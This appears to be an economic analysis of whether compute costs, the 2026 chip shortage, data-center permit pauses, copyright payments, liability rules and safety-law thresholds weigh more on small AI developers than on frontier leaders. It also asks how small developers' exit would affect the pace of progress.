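Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra apparently had the two highest scores. In early 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, so on this narrow count the number of leaders has risen from one to two. Their lead also seems insecure, since the OECD found that developers typically stay on its economic frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper model displaces them.

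Counting by compute gives a larger group. Epoch AI names five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which was formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed his AI company, xAI. All five were already training large models in 2024, and the newest, xAI, started in 2023. So no developer has left this group and none has joined it recently, while dozens of companies were entering the market below.

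Developers' ranking by compute did not determine which would have the best model. Epoch thought OpenAI might have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though its estimate for DeepMind ranged from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip). Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI, yet it was level with or close to OpenAI a year later. A rule that raised the cost of compute would probably not sort these five developers by size.

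Open-weight developers are some months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, at about the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Arcee's results suggest that the lag varies a lot from task to task. Half a year is still short compared with the two years that Epoch says it takes to build a very large data center.

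A writer at Epoch AI doubts that followers can close the gap just by copying the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply adopt the leaders' methods. Developers with a great deal of compute can also use the ideas that smaller ones publish. The follower in the last section's example, which could imitate the leaders for almost nothing, is therefore an extreme case.

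### Companies that left, merged or found new backers

In 2024, three technology giants each hired the founders and many of the researchers of a start-up that had trained its own large models, and paid to license its technology. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI in August. Adept said that continuing as planned would have meant spending a lot of its attention on raising money for its models. All three start-ups still existed afterwards, so a simple count of companies would not reflect how much they had sold.

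The researchers stayed in the field, but not always with the buyer, and keeping them could take compute as well as money. Google paid $2.7 billion to get back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start Character.AI. Less than two years later, Google cut the compute available to one of his teams, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

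The German start-up Aleph Alpha gave up next. It had announced more than $500 million of funding in late 2023, though part of that was research and business commitments rather than cash. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to software that could run other companies' models. Its founder argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. Cohere, a Canadian developer, agreed to buy it in April 2026. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* puts the value of the combined company at about $20 billion. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reports that the merged company would have more than 1,000 staff and that the deal still needed regulators' approval. The deal did not reduce the number of frontier developers, because Aleph Alpha had left the race about 19 months earlier.

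All four companies pulled back between March and September 2024, well before the price rises of 2026. Their retreats seem to fit the last section's account of sunk costs. Each had raised a lot of money by the standards of 2023, and each faced rivals that could spend several times as much on the next model.

xAI changed in a different way. It gained a richer parent when SpaceX bought it, and it kept Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch lists as the largest known AI data center, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. But in May 2026 it leased its older data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch newsletter, puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the rent, which also covers part of Colossus 2, at up to $15 billion a year. Hindustan Times gives a total of up to $45 billion, which would be three years at that rate. Anthropic's prospectus later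 listed a maximum of $120.5 billion for its SpaceXAI contract.

The lease moved chips from a developer with less demand for its models to one that had run out of capacity. The number of companies stayed the same, but more of the compute went to one of the top two developers in Epoch's index. This is what one would expect if a company temporarily scaled back its ambitions and rented out the chips it did not need.

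OpenAI veterans led by Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and it raised $2 billion five months later. It looked likely to go the same way as Inflection after it lost one co-founder to Meta and two more to OpenAI. But in March 2026 it struck a deal to install at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's newest hardware from 2027 (The Daily Upside, *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*), and in July it released its first open-weight model, Inkling. By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina (2026), *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, citing The Information). Nvidia's chief executive has said that 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. The new money would pay for about a tenth of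 that, so Thinking Machines will need to rent the rest or find someone else to build it.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also raised money without a product. It was worth about $32 billion when Nvidia invested in July 2026 and had shown nothing in public, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). The company had been using Google's chips, and Alphabet was already a shareholder. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the new money would let the company increase its compute tenfold within a year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the total raised at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it probably from Nvidia.

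Nvidia also backs Reflection AI and Poolside, two American companies working on open-weight models, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Unlike an ordinary investor in OpenAI, a chip maker has a reason to want many developers as customers, because two or three developers buying all its chips could bargain harder over price. Some of Nvidia's investment also comes back as chip orders. Small developers have stayed in business partly because Nvidia wants them as customers, and they would be vulnerable if that changed.

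### The compute shortage of 2026

The 2026 compute shortage is the closest thing to a test of how small developers fare when the price of an input jumps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about 10-fold. Large technology companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. New supply is slow to arrive because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

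Hindustan Times, citing the research company SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year. Earlier in the boom, a start-up could rent a cluster of chips from Amazon without a long commitment or a large upfront fee. Cloud companies now often ask for multi-year contracts with as much as 30 percent paid upfront, and some want a guarantor in case the start-up can't pay.

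The change in terms can matter more than the price. In an invented example, a start-up needs 1,000 chips, which used to cost $2 an hour each:

| | Before | During the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| Shortest contract | One month | Three years |
| Total owed after signing | $1.5 million | $84 million |
| Due at the start | Little or nothing | $25 million |

The price has risen by 60 percent, but the amount the start-up risks by signing is more than 50 times as large. Much of that money can't be recovered, so a start-up has a reason to wait if it doesn't yet know how many customers it will have. An investor quoted by Hindustan Times said buying too much could bankrupt a start-up, and buying too little could slow its growth and leave its users unhappy.

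Cohere, which investors valued at $6.8 billion in 2025, found that much of the computing capacity that suppliers had announced never arrived or was much smaller than promised. An infrastructure company committed money and compute to Arcee, but the deal collapsed when the data center was late. Other start-ups signed with suppliers that had poor security or weak equipment. One young company needed only 120 chips for two months but could not find a suitable contract, so Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, set up its own cluster.

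Hindustan Times calls the effect crippling for newcomers but doesn't name a developer that closed. Cohere was buying a rival, and Arcee raised new money in September 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). New companies were still starting too, including Discovery Loop, a lab co-founded by Jeff Dean, formerly Alphabet's chief scientist. This evidence comes from what well-known companies and their investors told reporters, so it would miss a team that gave up early because nobody would rent it chips.

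The leading developers also ran short of compute. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool caused frequent outages, and a co-founder went to see Musk in March to arrange to lease compute from xAI. Amodei also asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided against it for the time being. At Google, researchers argued over which projects should get chips. Sergey Brin sometimes overrode the formal process to favour projects he thought important, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

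A leading developer short of compute had more options than a small developer, which had to find someone to vouch for it. Anthropic could pay $5.0 billion for short-term compute in one quarter, about half its compute bill, and accept an operating loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's building plans as a case study and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' compute.

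Small developers could find it harder to get compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the five leading developers' own work still used less than half of the world's AI compute, but that their share might grow much larger within a few years. If it does, the leaders will be bidding for chips that cloud customers and small developers now rent.

The shortage is a weak test of the entry model, because demand for AI caused it. The same customers who used up the chips also paid developers more and made investors keener to fund new ones, so the market S grew along with the cost F. Small developers mostly survived a large rise in F, but they might not survive the same rise in a market that had stopped growing.

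### Costs that developers chose and costs that came from outside

We can learn even less about policy from the long rise in training costs, because developers chose it. Epoch's growth rates let us split the rise into quantity and price. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a little over 3.3, close to Epoch's figure of 3.5 for the annual growth in training cost. If developers had used the same amount of compute to train a model every year, the cost would have fallen by about a third a year.

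So the whole increase comes from developers choosing to train larger models, which is the escalation that Sutton described. No developer can easily stop on its own and stay at the frontier, but companies take on this cost because they expect to be paid for the better model. Permits, royalties or a tax on compute would not give them a better model to sell, although customers might trust a tested model more. The market's absorption of a tenfold rise in chosen costs since GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that it could absorb even a much smaller rise imposed by law.

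The 2026 rise in rental prices is closer to an imposed cost. A small developer cannot affect the market price of a chip-hour, and paying more does not get it a better model. For a frontier developer whose training bill grows 3.5 times a year, a 60 percent rise equals four or five months of growth it would have chosen anyway. The burden would be much heavier for Arcee. If the $20 million it spent on its run had all gone to rented compute, a 60 percent rise would have brought the cost to $32 million, about four-fifths of all the money it had raised by then.

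But the leaders helped cause this increase by buying so much compute. Whether or not they intended it, the effect can be the same as in Salop and Scheffman's model, where a dominant company gains from a cost that falls harder on its small rivals. The OECD expects energy prices and supply disruptions to hurt smaller rivals more too, because large companies that own their infrastructure can cope with them better.

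US export controls have imposed a cost on Chinese developers since 2022 by keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, at least officially. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai are among the strongest makers of open-weight models in the world, and Mint reports that Chinese open models still outperform American ones. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they have not driven them all out of the field. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, which leaves Chinese developers a large home market. A small developer in California or Paris would have no such protected market to help it absorb a new cost.

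## Do permits, copyright payments and liability rules weigh more on small developers?

Government or court rules can hurt small developers more than expensive chips do, or barely affect them. The effect depends on whether the cost grows with company size, whether large companies already own what the rule makes scarce, and whom the law exempts. The 2026 Texas pause on data centers shows how a freeze on permits favours companies that already have them.

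### The Texas pause

In a letter on 3 August, Texas governor Abbott (2026) told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection before approving any more. Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

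The same day, ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. It also paused Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that only the pause on environmental permits has ended. The agency was issuing them again by 16 November, but by 28 November ERCOT had given no public sign of ending its own pause.

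The audit itself cost companies little. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), it had more than 250 questions, and ERCOT received answers for 95 percent of the projects. The cost of answering is fixed, since a small site takes about as long to describe as a large one, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a data center. Waiting cost companies more, and the length of the wait depended on what a company had already built.

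The pause did not cover sites between 25 and 75 megawatts, which had to answer questions but were not part of Batch Zero, according to *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Gibson Dunn. This exemption would cover any data center that a small developer is likely to need for itself. Arcee's 2,048 chips, for example, draw only a few megawatts. But small developers mostly rent space in much larger buildings, so they depend on projects that the pause did cover.

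KERA News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) notes that developers can also avoid the grid connection by building a power plant on site. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this works in Texas. About half of the state's planned capacity will generate its own power, but the developers of some of those sites also want a grid connection. A gas plant also needs an air permit, which the environmental agency stopped issuing to data centers in September.

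Companies with finished buildings could carry on. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, by 10 September. Judging by the title, the first data-center permit after the freeze went to SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it provisionally put 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in the group that needed no further study. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts) from Batch Zero.

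A freeze on new data centers can benefit a company that already owns some, even if it delays that company's own plans. In an invented example, one company has 1,000 megawatts of data centers in use, another has none, and each wants to build 200 megawatts. Space rents for $2 million a megawatt per year, and each new megawatt would earn $500,000 a year after costs, so a one-year freeze costs each company $100 million. If the shortage raises rents by 10 percent and the first company's leases are up for renewal, it also collects an extra $200 million on its existing buildings. It comes out $100 million ahead, while the newcomer loses the full $100 million.

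The owner gains only if rent rises by at least 5 percent, and the Texas pause was probably too small to raise it that much. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported BloombergNEF's estimate that the pause affected almost 50 gigawatts of planned capacity, but much of that capacity was years from completion or would never have been built. Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office on 19 January. Rystad estimates that it would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027. Another year of pauses would leave the country with 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a 4 percent reduction that might begin to affect rents.

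Investors treated a new moratorium as bad news even for companies that already have data centers. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that in the days after the election, SpaceX's shares fell by 12.5 percent, Oracle's by 9 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by almost 19 percent. All three own data centers, but their share prices also depend on building many more. Zeitlin cites the research company Modo Energy, which counted 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas, 4.6 gigawatts with permits, and another 90 gigawatts that companies had only announced or submitted for study. If Hinojosa stops only new permits, the roughly 30 gigawatts already permitted or under construction can go ahead and the other 90 must wait.

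The companies facing the audit mostly supported it. KSAT's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) counted at least 43 that had publicly backed it within two weeks, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hinojosa took their support as proof that the rules suited them, the same suspicion that underlies the theory of raising rivals' costs. A lawyer who has represented large industrial companies told KSAT that data centers supported the audit because public anger had already led them to work on the problems it covers, and they expected to pass.

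The cost of connecting to the grid is more likely to do newcomers lasting harm. Rystad reports that Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027. A 100-megawatt data center could therefore need $150 million of collateral before it has a customer. The requirement is proportional to size, but a company with a good credit rating can provide collateral cheaply, while a new company may have to put up cash. In Texas, staff at the utility commission have proposed a standard contract under which customers would pay the full cost of their connection and a minimum bill based on the power they reserved.

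These rules can improve grid planning by removing projects that nobody will build. Rystad had already dropped most speculative projects from its forecast. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company whose analysis the American Public Power Association summarised, found that established developers were concentrating on sites they already had, while only a small fraction of new entrants' projects in states such as Texas and Utah were under active development. The rules mainly hurt companies that build data centers. Small AI developers would be affected later, when they had fewer landlords to choose from and faced stricter leases.

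### Copyright payments

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright payment by an AI developer so far, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each. In June, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, which US copyright law permits without payment, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

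US copyright damages depend on the number of works copied and hardly at all on the infringer's revenue. If the owner chooses fixed damages, the law ordinarily sets a minimum of $750 for each registered work, and a jury can award up to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the minimum alone is about $360 million. A start-up that trained on the same pirated library as Anthropic would owe the same minimum, even if it had few customers.

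Licences cost less, but their prices also depend more on the publisher's content than on the developer's revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year, and the Journal later put Amazon's deal with the New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. The table compares these sums with each payer's revenue at the time, and with the roughly $40 million Arcee had raised by the time it trained its model.

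| Payment | Size | Payer's yearly revenue | Share of that revenue | Compared with Arcee's $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion, once | Over $5 billion (August 2025 rate) | Up to 30% | About 37 times as much |
| OpenAI to News Corp, 2024 | About $50 million a year | About $3.7 billion (its forecast for 2024) | 1.4% | A quarter more, every year |
| Google to Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year | $307 billion (Alphabet, 2023) | 0.02% | Half as much again, every year |
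| Amazon to the New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | $638 billion (2024) | Under 0.01% | About half, every year |

Anthropic's investors could easily cover the one-off $1.5 billion settlement, since the company had announced $13 billion of new funding three days earlier. A year later, the same sum was about two weeks of its compute bill. No start-up of Arcee's size could have paid it, but a start-up could avoid such a settlement by buying and scanning books, which Alsup's ruling allows and which Anthropic also did with millions of printed copies. At an assumed $15 a book for a used copy and the scanning, the same 482,000 titles would cost about $7 million.

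The ruling on piracy punished a leading developer for something newcomers can avoid, but a ruling that training itself requires a licence would be much worse for newcomers. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the publisher HarperCollins gives an idea of the price, at $5,000 per title for three years, split between author and publisher. At that price, 482,000 books would cost $2.4 billion, which a new developer would have to find before it had a product.

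Higher courts have not settled which of these rules applies. The same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case because the plaintiffs had presented weak evidence, but he thought that unlicensed training would often be illegal. If he is right, large technology companies have an extra advantage. Their terms of service let Google use much of the material on YouTube, and Meta much of what its users post publicly, without buying it separately.

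Legal fees can force a small developer to close before a court rules on its case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search tool for lawyers, closed in early 2021 because of the cost of fighting a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters, the publisher whose legal summaries it had used. Ross lost the main ruling on fair use four years later, but by then even a win would not have saved the business.

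### Liability and insurance

Ross could lose only the assets it had. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages that a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care and engages too much in risky activity, because it won't have to pay for all the harm it causes.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and extra testing would halve that chance for $3 million a year. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. A leading developer with $50 billion of assets would have to pay the full $1 billion, so spending $3 million on testing reduces its expected loss by $5 million. A start-up with $40 million of assets can lose at most $40 million, so testing reduces its expected loss by only $200,000,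 and it skips the testing.

How rich a company must be before testing is worthwhile depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful, so it gains from the testing only if half a percent of its assets exceeds the $3 million cost, which requires assets above $600 million. Under a negligence rule that requires the testing, a company that does it owes nothing. Testing then removes the whole 1 percent risk of liability and is worthwhile for any company with assets above $300 million. Shavell derived the general result that negligence prompts care from companies too poor for strict liability to influence.

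Liability on its own can therefore favour a small developer. In the example, the leader pays $3 million for testing and expects to pay another $5 million a year in damages, while the start-up's expected cost is 1 percent of $40 million, or $400,000. Investors may put risky work in small companies for this reason. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared industries that exposed their workers to more or fewer long-term hazards such as carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Their evidence concerns illnesses that appear decades after exposure to chemicals, and some of the corporations they counted may have worked for the large companies that had shed the risk.

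The advantage disappears if the small company has to insure itself. An insurer that set its premium at exactly the expected loss would charge $10 million a year to cover the $1 billion, or $5 million if the company did the testing. The testing and the lower premium would together cost $8 million a year, a fifth of the start-up's assets. The start-up would not choose to buy this insurance, because it would be paying $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. But if the law or customers require it, insurance becomes a fixed cost, like a compliance team.

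That calculation assumes the danger depends on the model and not on how much people use it, as it would if someone could use the model to make a weapon. Other harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of conversations. A fair premium for those harms would be proportional to use, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's customers would pay about a tenth as much. Mandatory insurance weighs most on small developers when it covers rare, enormous harms.

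Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In October it had reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for its AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed paying claims with their investors' money. Start-ups can't insure themselves the way a company with tens of billions in cash can.

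A developer's ability to cover legal claims also affects its sales. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. A start-up can write the same clause into its contracts, but the promise is only as good as its ability to pay. A bank or hospital choosing between two similar models therefore has a reason to pay more for the one from the richer company. A start-up might sell through a large cloud company that provides the guarantee in return for a share of the revenue.

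### Thresholds in safety laws

Lawmakers know that fixed costs hurt small companies, and most frontier safety laws exempt them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts models by training compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

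California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish some information about a new model when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also use a $500 million revenue threshold.

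The table applies these lines to four invented companies.

| Company | Training compute | Last year's revenue | EU duties for systemic risk | State duties above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Richly funded lab with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | Yes | No |
| Follower | 3 × 10²⁵ | $400 million | Yes | No |
| Small open-weight developer | 10²⁴ | $30 million | No | No |

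Under a revenue test, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars without selling anything, could train a very capable model and still be exempt from the heaviest state duties. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing for frontier models, which would have covered such a lab. Later amendments replaced this with a revenue test. The original test is better for anyone mainly worried about dangerous models, since a company that can afford a $100 million training run can also afford a safety team.

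A limit based on company size also misses dangerous models that are cheap to make. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The cheap followers described in the last section provide some support for his argument.

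A threshold can also discourage a company from growing past it. Suppose the duties above $500 million cost $10 million a year and a company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It needs another $25 million in sales to pay for the duties, so a company that would otherwise end the year between $500 million and $525 million is better off staying just below the threshold. France had a similar threshold at 50 employees, where many labour laws began to apply. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found an unusually large number of French companies with just under 50 employees. They estimated that the cost of the laws was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

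AI developers grow too fast for the same thing to happen often. A company whose revenue rises by 10 percent a month goes from $500 million to $525 million in about two weeks, and its investors would not want it to stop growing. The incentive to stay below a threshold is stronger with the compute threshold in the EU's Act. A follower can choose to train with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations and then use more compute each time the model answers a question, and its customers might not notice much difference. For a time this could hold followers back while the leaders, who must exceed the threshold anyway, continue as before.

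Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules concern an earlier draft of the EU's AI Act and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021, a study for the European Commission led by Andrea Renda at the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system (written procedures for checking its own work) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, used figures from that study to argue that a small company deploying a high-risk system could face up to €400,000 in costs. The CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have a quality management system and that no company needs a new one for each product.

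Even €400,000 is only about 1 percent of what Arcee had raised by 2026, but it could be most of the yearly budget of a five-person company that adapts someone else's model for hospitals. These estimates predate the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so they leave out the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. That testing could cost much more, because it requires scarce specialists and a lot of compute.

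California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and far less for OpenAI. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million, and a developer with €50 million in turnover could be fined up to 30 percent of it.

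### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

We can't yet see how AI safety laws affect the number of developers, but economists have studied an earlier law that raised fixed costs across a digital industry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for handling personal data, such as consent, and to keep records of what they do with it. It applies to businesses of almost every size, and only narrowly exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees from record-keeping.

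*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar tasks. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors when serving users in the EU. They tended to keep the largest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew. A before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other events, but the sudden drop suggests the law caused it. Vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The change lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

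Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger and more lasting effect on apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store because of the law, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Janssen and her colleagues used a model of how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose among them to estimate the law's long-run effect. They estimated that it cut both app use and the benefit to users by about a third.

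Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their exit may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If developers launch half as many apps, about half of the unexpected successes never appear. The estimate of the long-run loss depends heavily on the assumption that success is unpredictable, and on the model's account of how much people value a wider choice of apps. It also leaves out any benefit from better privacy.

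The app result probably applies best to companies that build products on other people's models. Like app developers, they are numerous, have small budgets and often fail. A cost of a few hundred thousand euros could stop many of them from starting, but their number is a poor measure of how fast frontier models improve. Paperwork on the scale of the GDPR's would hardly affect a company's decision to start developing frontier models.

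The study of web vendors is less directly relevant to frontier developers. Websites dropped small vendors even though the law did not require it, probably because a well-known name seemed safer or because they could not check every supplier. Businesses that buy AI may do the same. A follower that California exempts from its framework rule might still lose a contract because the buyer wants a published framework, an outside audit and a promise to pay legal costs.

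## If small developers leave, do the leaders slow down?

When a small developer leaves, AI progress slows only if the remaining companies then do less research or get less out of it. In the free-entry example, total research spending fell from 50 to 30 to 20 as developers left, but each remaining company spent as much as before. The effect on the best available model depends on how much the remaining companies had been learning from those that left, and on who gets the departed companies' staff, chips and customers.

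### Two pictures of pace

Perhaps the strongest company's own research sets the pace. Its rivals do similar work behind closed doors, and when one of them shuts, the leader carries on as before. Or perhaps developers advance together, through published papers, open-weight models and staff who change jobs, so that every exit takes something away from the rest. One formula covers both cases:

useful research = L + s × (everyone else's research)

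L is the leader's own research, and s is the fraction of its rivals' research that the leader can use. If s is 0, the leader benefits only from its own research. If s is 1, a dollar a rival spends on research helps the leader as much as a dollar the leader spends itself.

Suppose the leader spends 40 on research, the other large developers spend 50 between them, and small developers spend 10. Let s be the share of other developers' research that the leader can use. If s is 0, the leader's useful research is 40 whether or not the small developers leave. If s is 0.5, it falls from 70 to 65 when they leave, and if s is 1, it falls from 100 to 90.

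Those figures apply if the small developers' resources disappear from the field. If the leader instead takes half of their staff and chips and the other large developers take the rest, the research useful to the leader at s = 0.5 rises from 70 to 72.5, because the leader can now fully use work that it could only half use before. On these numbers, a small developer's exit would slow the leader down only if each dollar the small developer spent had been worth more to the leader than 75 cents of the leader's own research. This is possible if small developers try things that large ones overlook.

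The number of developers can matter even if they learn nothing from each other, because it is hard to know in advance who will succeed. Suppose each of five large developers has an independent 30 percent chance of making the next big advance within a year, and each of ten small ones has a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86 percent, or 83 percent without the small developers. If two of the large ones also leave, it falls to 66 percent.

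### What leaders have taken from small developers

Small developers account for very little of the field's spending. Arcee's $20 million training run cost about as much as Anthropic spent on research and training every 15 hours in early 2026. If small developers' exit would slow the field, it must be because the field would lose their ideas.

Some widely used ideas came from small groups. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese start-up, published rotary position embeddings, a way of giving a language model information about the order of words. Google used the method in its PaLM model a year later, and Meta used it in Llama. In 2022 Tri Dao and other researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up the main calculation in a language model by moving less data around the chip. OpenAI discloses little about its best models, but when it released the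 open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it said it had used both methods. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta hoped to adopt some of the advances published by DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer.

Leaders can also hire the people with the ideas. Keller Jordan was working outside the large companies when he developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. OpenAI hired him at the end of 2024. Moonshot AI, a Chinese follower, published a version of Muon that worked at large scale and used it to train a trillion-parameter model.

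Most of the larger advances came from the leaders. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI published early scaling laws. OpenAI also released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek published a recipe for a similar one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. If so, DeepSeek's work was new to the public but partly duplicated what OpenAI already had. We can't tell how often such duplication happens, because leaders rarely disclose what they have borrowed or what they had already discovered.

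Neither rotary embeddings nor FlashAttention required a frontier training run. If higher costs pushed a developer into building smaller models, it could still come up with such methods, so the field might keep many of the developer's ideas after losing it as a competitor. The field would lose more if the developer's researchers joined a leader that didn't publish, because the leader's rivals would not gain their work.

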